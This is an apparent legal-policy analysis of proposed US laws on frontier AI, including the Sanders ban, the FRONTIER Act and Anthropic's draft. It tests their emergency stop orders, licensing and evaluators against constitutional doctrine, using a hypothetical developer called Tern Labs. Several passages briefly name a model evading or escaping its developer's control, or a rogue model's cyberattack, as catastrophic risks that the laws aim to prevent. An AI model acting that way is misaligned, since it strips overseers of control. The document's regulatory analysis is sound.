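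Suppose Tern tests its model on 100 kinds of work, and the model beats the average adult at 85 of them but the best specialists at only 30. Tern has built a superintelligence if "human" performance means that of an ordinary person, but not if it means that of the leading experts. The outcome could also change if Tern split "law" into ten domains and left "medicine" as one. Sanders and Casar compare the penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a nuclear weapon is much easier to recognize than a superintelligence.

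The second half of the definition has a problem of proof more than of vagueness. Whether a model could disempower humanity is a reasonably clear question, but nobody can test it directly, so prosecutors would have to rely on smaller tests and experts' predictions. In a criminal trial, that difficulty would usually help the defendant.

The ban also covers models that are not superintelligent. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

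Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw the leading developers' current models. The sponsors' press release supports this, stating that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. If the sponsors are right that models can already automate research, it doesn't matter whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

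Breadth alone does not make a law vague, since Congress could ban every current frontier model in clear terms. The bill is harder to interpret for less capable models. For example, a student might have an open model on a laptop that writes and tests small training programs, and so automates some AI research, though not very well. The student "possesses" it, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms could apply to unaffiliated individuals as well as to certain decision-makers at companies.

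The government could answer that the criminal penalties apply only to people who violate the law recklessly or intentionally. Courts treat this kind of requirement as a partial cure for vagueness because it protects people who had no idea they might be breaking the law. It helps less when the law's meaning is in doubt, because a careful developer who read the definition and worried that it might cover its model would be aware of the risk, and so could look more reckless than one that had never read the bill. Congress could solve much of this problem by letting developers ask for a ruling in advance and protecting those who follow it.

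### A pause that the regulator has to end

Unlike the bill's ban, its pause involves delegation. It would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Those systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tom's Guide reports that companies would also need authorization to develop advanced models and that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected, changed or disabled.

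The sponsors describe the purpose of the rules as "safe and secure development and deployment". That aim would probably satisfy the current test, as "requisite to protect the public health" did in the air-quality case. But the department would control development as well as release, across the whole frontier of the industry, so a court would likely want more guidance from Congress than it would for a narrower law. A short list of dangers for the rules to address would help, and the precursor traits could serve as that list if Congress defined them better.

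The condition for ending the pause is more unusual. In the barium dioxide case, the President could raise a duty after finding a fact about foreign costs, which he did not control. Here the pause would end when the department finished its own work. If its staff worked slowly, or a later Congress refused to fund them, developers would have to keep waiting, and the department would not need to refuse anyone or give a reason.

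A pause on AI development until the Secretary issues rules does not clearly violate the nondelegation doctrine, because Congress itself would have chosen the pause and decided that development must wait for the rules. But a Secretary who disliked AI could extend the pause indefinitely by not issuing them, much as President Roosevelt could forbid hot oil shipments or allow them. A deadline would answer much of this objection. Congress could require the rules within 12 months and write interim rules into the statute that would take effect if the Secretary was late. If Congress wanted the pause to continue through any delay, it could say so, and voters would then know whom to hold responsible.

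If Congress imposed a pause on everyone, Tern could not demand a hearing first. It would have a much better claim to a hearing if the department ordered it to disable a particular model, because the order would depend on facts about that model that Tern might dispute. The sponsors also want what they call a "corporate death penalty", and Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose their authorization to operate. Losing that authorization would be far worse than losing a teaching job, as in *Roth*, and a court would almost certainly require a hearing first unless there was an emergency.

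The bill was still in committee in November. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. A shorter bill could avoid most of the delegation questions by omitting the new department and the approval regime, but it would still have to define what it bans. According to Reason, the September bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

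### Is due process really a minor problem?

Mark and Scher would probably expect these bills to face more trouble from administrative law than from due process. In their summary they call due process concerns about approval laws "negligible", but in a heading they write that such laws "may implicate procedural due process". Mark (2025) is more careful in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, where he sees minimal obstacles in substantive due process and equal protection but treats procedural due process separately, as a reason to define when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. MIRI, where Scher works, presents the project as a starting point, because the topic was outside its team's expertise.

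They also analyze a federal approval regime under the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts the states, instead of the Fifth. The mistake has little effect on their conclusions because the tests under the two amendments are much the same.

Mark and Scher's own best example shows why "negligible" is too strong. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover the damages claimed, and it refused to consider who was at fault. The Supreme Court held that before suspending a license, the state had to consider whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver would be found liable. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI developer may likewise be entitled to a hearing before it loses a license, except in an emergency. The case also suggests that if Congress let an agency withdraw approval only from dangerous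 models, the agency would have to hear evidence about whether Tern's model was dangerous.

Mark and Scher suggest that licenses should lapse unless the developer renews them in time, so that nobody acquires a permanent entitlement. This would work, but shorter licenses would give a slow agency more decisions to make. If Tern's approval expired every six months and a renewal took eight months, Tern would lose approval for its product through delay alone. Congress could prevent that by keeping the old approval in force while a timely renewal was pending, as it does for broadcasters.

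Their claim that rulemaking is slow is better supported. A major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review before the agency publishes it for comment. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments.

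The Paperwork Reduction Act can add more time, because an agency generally needs White House clearance to put the same questions to ten or more people. Mark and Scher estimate that clearance takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, apparently because their estimate leaves out the final 60-day review. Some of this work can happen while the agency is writing its rule, so the clearance time can't simply be added to the rulemaking time. Either one is long enough for a developer to release a new model before the agency has decided how to test the last one.

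Agencies can sometimes skip public comment for "good cause". The D.C. Circuit allowed this for a 2003 rule on revoking pilots' certificates for security reasons, even though the September 11 attacks had happened well over a year earlier. But a trial court blocked the federal COVID-19 mask requirement for travelers, partly because it thought health officials had misused the exception. An AI agency could not be sure that a judge would agree with it about what was urgent. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI regulation from public comment, White House review and the paperwork law.

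These delays could hurt either the public or the developer, depending on what the law allows in the meantime. Under S. 2938 or Warner's July bill, developers could keep releasing models while the government worked out its methods, so the public would bear the risk of delay. Under the Sanders bill, the same 240 days would extend the pause, so Tern would have as much reason as any safety advocate to want faster rulemaking.

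Delay is also a due process problem, though Mark and Scher's division between the two subjects tends to hide this. In the horse trainer's case, New York offered a hearing but set no date for it, and the Supreme Court found that unconstitutional. An agency that never decides whether to restore Tern's license deprives Tern of it as effectively as one that refuses. The exemptions Mark and Scher want would also remove public comment, which is slow but is one way for developers to learn what an agency will demand. If Congress removes public comment, it should require the agency to publish its tests before applying them.

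### Rewriting the penalty clause

The penalty clause in Warner's July bill is a good candidate for redrafting because its definition is unclear, its fine grows daily and the agency has no deadline. Suppose Tern gives the NSA access on February 20 and releases its model on March 1, nine days later instead of 21. The Attorney General sends a notice, but Tern keeps the model available to avoid cutting off its customers. The NSA sends its guidance on June 1. By then the model has been available for 92 days, so Tern owes at least $9.2 million, mostly because the NSA was slow.

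Congress could replace the clause with something like this:

> (A) A provider that releases a covered model less than 21 days after giving the NSA access shall pay a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each day the model is available before the 21 days have passed.
>
> (B) The NSA shall send any security guidance within those 21 days. Once the 21 days have passed, a provider may release the model without penalty even if it has not received guidance.
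>
> (C) A provider owes no penalty for a model that, before release, scored below the danger levels the Secretary of Commerce had published at least 30 days earlier.
>
> (D) Before seeking a penalty, the Attorney General shall give the provider written reasons and the unclassified evidence, and allow 14 days for a reply. The government must prove the violation in federal court. No penalty accrues while the provider is disputing, in good faith, whether this section covers the model.

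Under the new clause, Tern would owe a penalty for the 12 days from March 1 to March 12, at most $1.2 million, and the NSA could no longer increase the fine by doing nothing. If Tern withheld access, the penalty would keep growing until 21 days after it gave the NSA access, so a developer could not save money by ignoring the law.

Under paragraph (C), the university's researchers could run the published tests and release their translation model without having to guess what a determined chemist might do to it. The board could recommend the danger levels, but the Secretary would publish them, because some board members would work for Tern's competitors. The tests should include an attempt to modify the model. Otherwise, a developer could pass them with safeguards that someone else could remove in an afternoon.

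A developer might exploit paragraph (D) by inventing a dispute to stop the penalty from growing. The good-faith requirement reduces this risk, and a judge could impose the full amount on a company that was only stalling. Without paragraph (D), a developer would have to choose between obeying an order it believes is unlawful and risking a fine that grows every day, the choice that troubled the Supreme Court in the railroad case.

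The new clause would not let the NSA stop a release. If its staff discovered on day 20 that Tern's model could shut down a power grid, they could warn Tern and send their guidance, but Tern could still release the model on day 21. Congress would have to separately grant the power to block a release, with its own standard and hearing.

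## Bills that let the government stop a model

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier models, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that Warner's July bill leaves out. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft that would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both provide for stop orders but would not require government approval before release.

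Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan announced a revised version in November but had not published its full text by the end of the month.

### Which models and which dangers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, which settles one of the questions S. 2938 leaves open about how to count them.

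Larger developers have more duties. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it by the time of release, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a plan for controlling catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year. If it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI, it must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO). Only about five companies are that large, according to Parshall's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute for AI Policy. However, the Secretary's emergency orders could apply to any frontier developer.

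A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This limit makes the power easy to defend against a nondelegation challenge. The companies in *Big Time Vapes* complained that the FDA could bring new products under the law. The Under Secretary could only remove developers from the law's coverage.

The limit is bad for safety, though. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, the Under Secretary could do nothing about those models. Congress would be telling the Under Secretary to set a threshold that covers the dangerous developers and to take better algorithms into account, while forbidding the Under Secretary to lower it. Parshall wants the bill to allow reductions. Congress could allow them and still keep control by writing a minimum threshold, such as 10²⁵, into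 the statute.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
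- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This list is much more specific than "public interest" or "safe", and would easily give the Secretary an intelligible principle. It also has some odd effects. If Tern Labs' model helped 200 poisoners kill one person each, no single incident would be large enough to count. Information counts as public only if people can find it outside other AI models, so Tern probably could not defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

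The weak point is the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", because a risk can be present long before the disaster itself. If Tern's model creates a material chance today that terrorists will release a pathogen in three years, the risk is already present. On that reading, nearly any very capable model might qualify, and the Secretary could choose which developers to stop, much as the President could choose whether to forbid hot oil.

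A court would probably reject that reading because it makes "imminent" almost meaningless. Judges can consider the ordinary meaning of a word even when Congress has defined it. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to treat a woman's attempt to give her husband's lover a rash as the use of a "chemical weapon", even though the statute defined that term very broadly. Congress could avoid the dispute by borrowing from the mining law and making the test whether the harm could happen before the developer had time to fix the problem.

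### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVOs would instead judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They must consider the probability and size of both. The bill does not define "benefit" or explain how to weigh benefits against deaths.

Suppose Tern's model is worth $500 million a year to its customers and adds a 1-in-100 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or an average of ten deaths a year. If an IVO values a life at $13 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use to assess safety rules, the risk comes to $130 million a year. The benefits are almost four times as large, so the model passes. Many people would be appalled by a 1-in-100 chance of such an attack, and an IVO that gave extra weight to large disasters could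 fail the same model. The definition seems to allow either method.

The standard also leaves out how easily a developer could reduce the risk. If a $2 million filter would cut Tern's risk in half, Tern would not need to install it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Congress could add a requirement to adopt any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

The standard gives an IVO some guidance, but not much. An IVO could not fail Tern over its politics or insist on zero risk. The FDA similarly weighs a drug's risks against its benefits, and the current nondelegation test would very probably allow the standard. But whoever applies it has to decide how many possible deaths to accept, a choice Justice Rehnquist thought belonged to Congress. That choice is harder than it is for drugs, because a cancer patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit, while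 an attack could kill people who had never used Tern's model.

This matters less in the July bill, because nobody can stop a model just for failing the benefits test. The Secretary's emergency power depends only on imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could suspend a model that an IVO had found acceptable. The Secretary could consider benefits, since issuing an order is optional, but Congress would have given no instructions about how.

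### How an emergency order would work

Suppose a government laboratory reports on March 20 that Tern's model, released on March 1, has helped the laboratory's testers design a new cyberweapon. The Secretary would first consult the Under Secretary and make a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would not need a technical assessment at this stage.

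Tern would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard before any order. The Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing and promptly give Tern a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, which takes effect when Tern receives it. The order must describe what makes the model dangerous, what Tern has to stop doing and what would get the order lifted. It can be narrow, for instance requiring Tern only to block requests for help with hacking, or broad enough to stop training and internal use of the model.

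Tern would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after the request to hold one and decide. If Tern asked on March 20, the Secretary would have to decide by April 19. The provisional order would expire a week after the decision or 45 days after the order began, whichever came first.

To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order needs a written finding with the supporting facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, it also needs a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.

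In this example, a final order issued on April 26 would last until July 25, more than three weeks after Tern expected its rivals to catch up. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, including a repaired one, unless it provided otherwise. Tern could ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days.

Anyone bound by an order who violated it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. Vagueness would be less of a problem here than in the Sanders bill, because a defendant would have received an order describing what to stop.

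### Testing the orders against the checklist

The procedure has all five features on the emergency-order checklist, though some are weaker than they look. The hazard is better defined than the "imminent hazard" in *Touby*, except for the problem with the word "imminent". The Secretary must give written reasons, brief for a provisional order and detailed for a final one.

The hearing would come reasonably fast. A mistaken order would shorten Tern's lead by about 30 days, or 37 if the Secretary left the order in place for the last week, compared with 90 days under the banking timetable in *Mallen*. That is still a lot for a company that did nothing wrong, but a court would probably accept it if the evidence of danger was serious.

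Delay would also usually hurt the Secretary more than the developer. If the Secretary never decided Tern's case, the provisional order would end after 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another without materially different facts. These limits avoid the open-ended delay in *Barchi*.

The right to a hearing covers only the provisional order, so Tern might get one hearing in March or April and then face a series of 90-day renewals without another. It could still apply to have the order lifted, or go to court. Congress should add a new hearing at the first renewal, when the emergency will be four or five months old and the Secretary will have had plenty of time to prepare.

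At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal procurement rules on suspending contractors use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the same meaning applied here, Tern could present the better evidence and still lose. Suppose the government's laboratory finds that the model completes six of ten steps in an attack, and a more careful university study finds only two. A hearing officer might prefer the university's study but still uphold the order because the government's belief was reasonable. This standard is sensible for the first few weeks, but for a final order, Congress should require the Secretary to show that the danger more likely than not exists.

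The bill would require the Secretary to give Tern "all information" behind the order, with no stated exception for classified material. This goes further than *Ralls*, which required the government to disclose only unclassified evidence. The difference may be unintended, since the bill allows a classified annex when the Secretary reports to Congress. If the best evidence was an intercepted foreign message, the Secretary would have to show it to Tern or not rely on it. A provision for unclassified summaries would be safer for both sides.

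### Forty-five days without a judge

Tern could not ask a court to review the evidence behind a provisional order, because the bill bars every court from reviewing or suspending one until the Secretary issues a final order. Tern could then sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could overturn the final order if it found it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, but the order would stay in force until then. This is still better for a developer than export-control law, which provides no such claim.

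The Secretary could suspend Tern's model for 45 days and let the provisional order expire without making it final, leaving Tern with nothing to challenge under the statute. An official who wanted to help one of Tern's rivals could do considerable damage this way without defending the evidence before a judge. The Secretary would have to report the order to four congressional committees within three days, which might discourage such abuse.

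The bill makes an exception for claims that its emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. Tern could use this exception to bring a nondelegation challenge immediately. It is less clear whether the exception covers a complaint that the Secretary had no good reason to skip notice in Tern's case. A court would probably hear that complaint anyway, because the judges in *Ralls* read a bar on review as not covering challenges to the fairness of the procedure.

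Another problem is that anyone prosecuted for violating a final order could not challenge its validity at trial. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted a similar limit for meat sellers who had broken wartime price rules, because they had already had a chance to challenge the rules in a special court. A developer under a final order would also have had an earlier chance to challenge it, but a developer charged with violating a provisional order might not have. *Touby* upheld the drug law partly because a defendant could challenge the temporary ban at trial. Adding a sentence that preserves this defense would remove most of the constitutional risk.

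### The only way to stop a model

The emergency section would also bar federal officials, including the President, from limiting a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, except by using this procedure. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

This rule would have helped Anthropic in June 2026 only if a court had decided that the export letter was really about catastrophic risk. The government could have answered that it was worried about foreign intelligence services. The rule also wouldn't cover an official who cites a smaller or more distant danger, so that official might have more freedom than one who thinks disaster is close. Congress could close this gap by covering any restriction based on a model's dangerous capabilities, with an exception for ordinary export controls.

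Parshall objects that the bill does not explain how agencies would coordinate during a cyberattack by a rogue model. The FBI, the government's cybersecurity agency and perhaps the Pentagon would all respond, but only Commerce could act against the model. He also points out that the bill has no severability clause, which would specify whether the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down part of it. He is mainly worried about the provision that overrides state laws, but the emergency section has the same problem. If a court struck down the Secretary's power to act but kept the rule that nobody else may, the federal government would be unable to stop a catastrophe. Judges would probably strike down both together, but Congress should not rely on that.

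### What the private evaluators would decide

To become an IVO, an organization would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its methods for judging developers and how it would keep those methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license it only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the IVO lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or relied on obsolete methods.

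An IVO would assess a developer's whole system for controlling catastrophic risk, including risk from models the developer uses only internally. It would not approve each model before release. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. The developer would have two weeks to respond to a regular report and one week to respond to an urgent one, and the IVO would then give its opinion of the response.

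If an IVO concluded that a model's poor risk controls created an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary could then issue an order or do nothing. Smaller developers would not need an IVO, so the Secretary might learn about their models only from incident reports or government testing. Parshall notes that the bill gives the department no power to demand documents when it investigates an incident.

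An IVO therefore has very little governmental power. It can't stop a model, fine a developer or make a developer adopt its recommendations. It can demand access to a developer's records and systems. Refusing could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, but only the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could sue to collect. This access is the closest equivalent to the stable searches in the horse-racing cases, but it is a weaker power because each developer chooses its own IVO. A court would very likely reject a private delegation challenge to the July bill.

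Because developers could choose their IVO, they could look for the one with the easiest tests, and an IVO that wanted business would have a reason to be lenient. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments. The bill would also require an IVO's license to be revoked if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer. But the bill doesn't provide for a hearing before revocation. Since an IVO would lose its license for specified failures, it could argue, like the horse trainer Barchi, that it had a property interest in the license and was entitled to a hearing.

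Much also depends on whether the Under Secretary's office can do its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post and that the bill provides no funding for the office. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. That is probably constitutional because the Under Secretary would be a less senior officer, with the Secretary keeping the final say over emergency orders. The office would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. If it was late, developers could keep releasing models, and the largest ones would not need an IVO until a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed.

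### The November revision

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would add corrective orders and have the government assign evaluators to developers. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would allow state laws that are more protective.

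Corrective orders would address an objection from one of the bill's supporters. In July, Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, asked for tools to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the July text, Tern could receive a terrible report in January and legally ignore its recommendations, and the government could not act until the danger became imminent.

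The constitutional questions would become more serious, however. If officials could order Tern to fix its safeguards whenever the model's benefits did not outweigh its risks, the benefits standard would bind Tern directly. The standard would probably pass the current nondelegation test, but Justice Gorsuch would have a much stronger objection to it than to the emergency orders. Officials would also have less excuse for acting before hearing from Tern. If the danger were months away, they would have time to show Tern the evidence, consider its reply and explain their decision before requiring an expensive change.

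Assigning evaluators would stop developers from shopping for an easy IVO. The evaluators would look more like agents of the government, though, particularly if Tern had to let them in. A private delegation challenge would still be weak if an official made every binding decision. But Tern should be able to object to an evaluator that has worked for a rival, because it could no longer protect itself by choosing a different one. The Washington Legal Foundation's argument about appointments would be harder to dismiss if evaluators made decisions instead of recommendations.

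### Anthropic's alternative: ask a judge first

In June Anthropic proposed giving the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework would also tie penalties to global revenue.

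The draft bill that leaked in October put tighter limits on who could use the power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The department would need a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Private evaluators would have to report such a risk to the department within 72 hours.

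This plan almost eliminates the nondelegation problem, because Congress would define the danger and Commerce could not stop anyone unless a judge found that the danger existed. The due process problem would also be small, because Tern would normally see the government's evidence and answer it before losing any sales.

The proposals differ in who makes the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would decide, and a judge would uphold the decision if it was reasonable and lawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide, and Commerce would have to persuade them. If two good studies disagreed about Tern's model, the Secretary would probably win under the FRONTIER Act, but Commerce could easily lose under Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft therefore gives Tern more protection from a biased official, but it also makes a judge with no technical staff responsible for deciding whether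 a model could help cause an epidemic.

How much the lost speed matters depends on the kind of release. Suppose Tern plans to publish its weights at 9 a.m. on Saturday, and an evaluator finds on Friday evening that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The Secretary could send a provisional order within the hour. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to write a request, attach the evidence and find a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders overnight, sometimes without hearing the other side, so the government might still stop the release in time if the draft allowed that procedure. But if the judge wanted to question an expert at 10 a.m. on Saturday, thousands of people might already have the weights by then. If Tern only sold access through its own servers, a day's delay would usually matter much less.

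Safety advocates called Anthropic's leaked draft bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would only require evaluators to register, whereas an independent verification organization (IVO) needs a license. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

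The criticism is fair about the evaluators, because registration alone would not require an official to check their methods before they started work. It is less convincing about the court, since a judge who can act overnight might be fast enough in most cases and would be harder for a developer's rivals to influence. The weights case is the exception, and Congress could deal with it by combining the two bills, so that the Secretary could block a release for 72 hours and the block would then end unless a judge extended it. Tern would lose at most three days to a mistaken order, instead of up to 45 without ordinary court review.

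### The Senate talks and kill switches

Ted Cruz has been negotiating a separate bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a September Reuters report on the bill's terms. Developers of the most advanced models would be required to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

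That order of events is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Anthropic's draft, because the company would have to sue after the government had acted. The word "unsafe" would probably satisfy the current nondelegation test, especially if Congress tied it to catastrophic risks. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and had published no text. Punchbowl reported, according to the financial headline service Newsquawk, that Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, and that this and other disagreements had put an earlier deal on hold.

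Another idea is the kill switch, the subject of the AI Kill Switch Act. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a general proposal that certain companies should keep the ability to stop their systems after a breach. Such a duty is a safety requirement, like requiring brakes on a train, and it delegates very little if Congress describes what the switch must do. A law that also let an official order Tern to use the switch would be a stop-order law, and it would have to define the danger and provide a prompt hearing. A switch would do little to stop copies of an open model running on other people's computers, so Congress would have to decide whether developers could still publish their weights.

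None of these proposals had become law by early December. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas for a final bill. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control.

| Proposal | If the government does nothing | Standard for a stop order | Who decides | Burden of proof | Court review |
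| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer may release | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | On the Secretary, who needs "adequate evidence" at the hearing | After a final order; sooner for some constitutional claims |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer may release | Foreseeable, near-term risk of listed catastrophes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | On the Commerce Department | Before the model has to stop |
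| Senate talks, as of September | The developer may apparently release | Model judged unsafe; no published definition | The government; its exact powers undecided | No published rule | After a block, if the company sues |
| Kill-switch duty, as AP describes it | The developer may release if it can still stop the system | None; the duty is to keep a working switch | The company | No published rule | No published rule |
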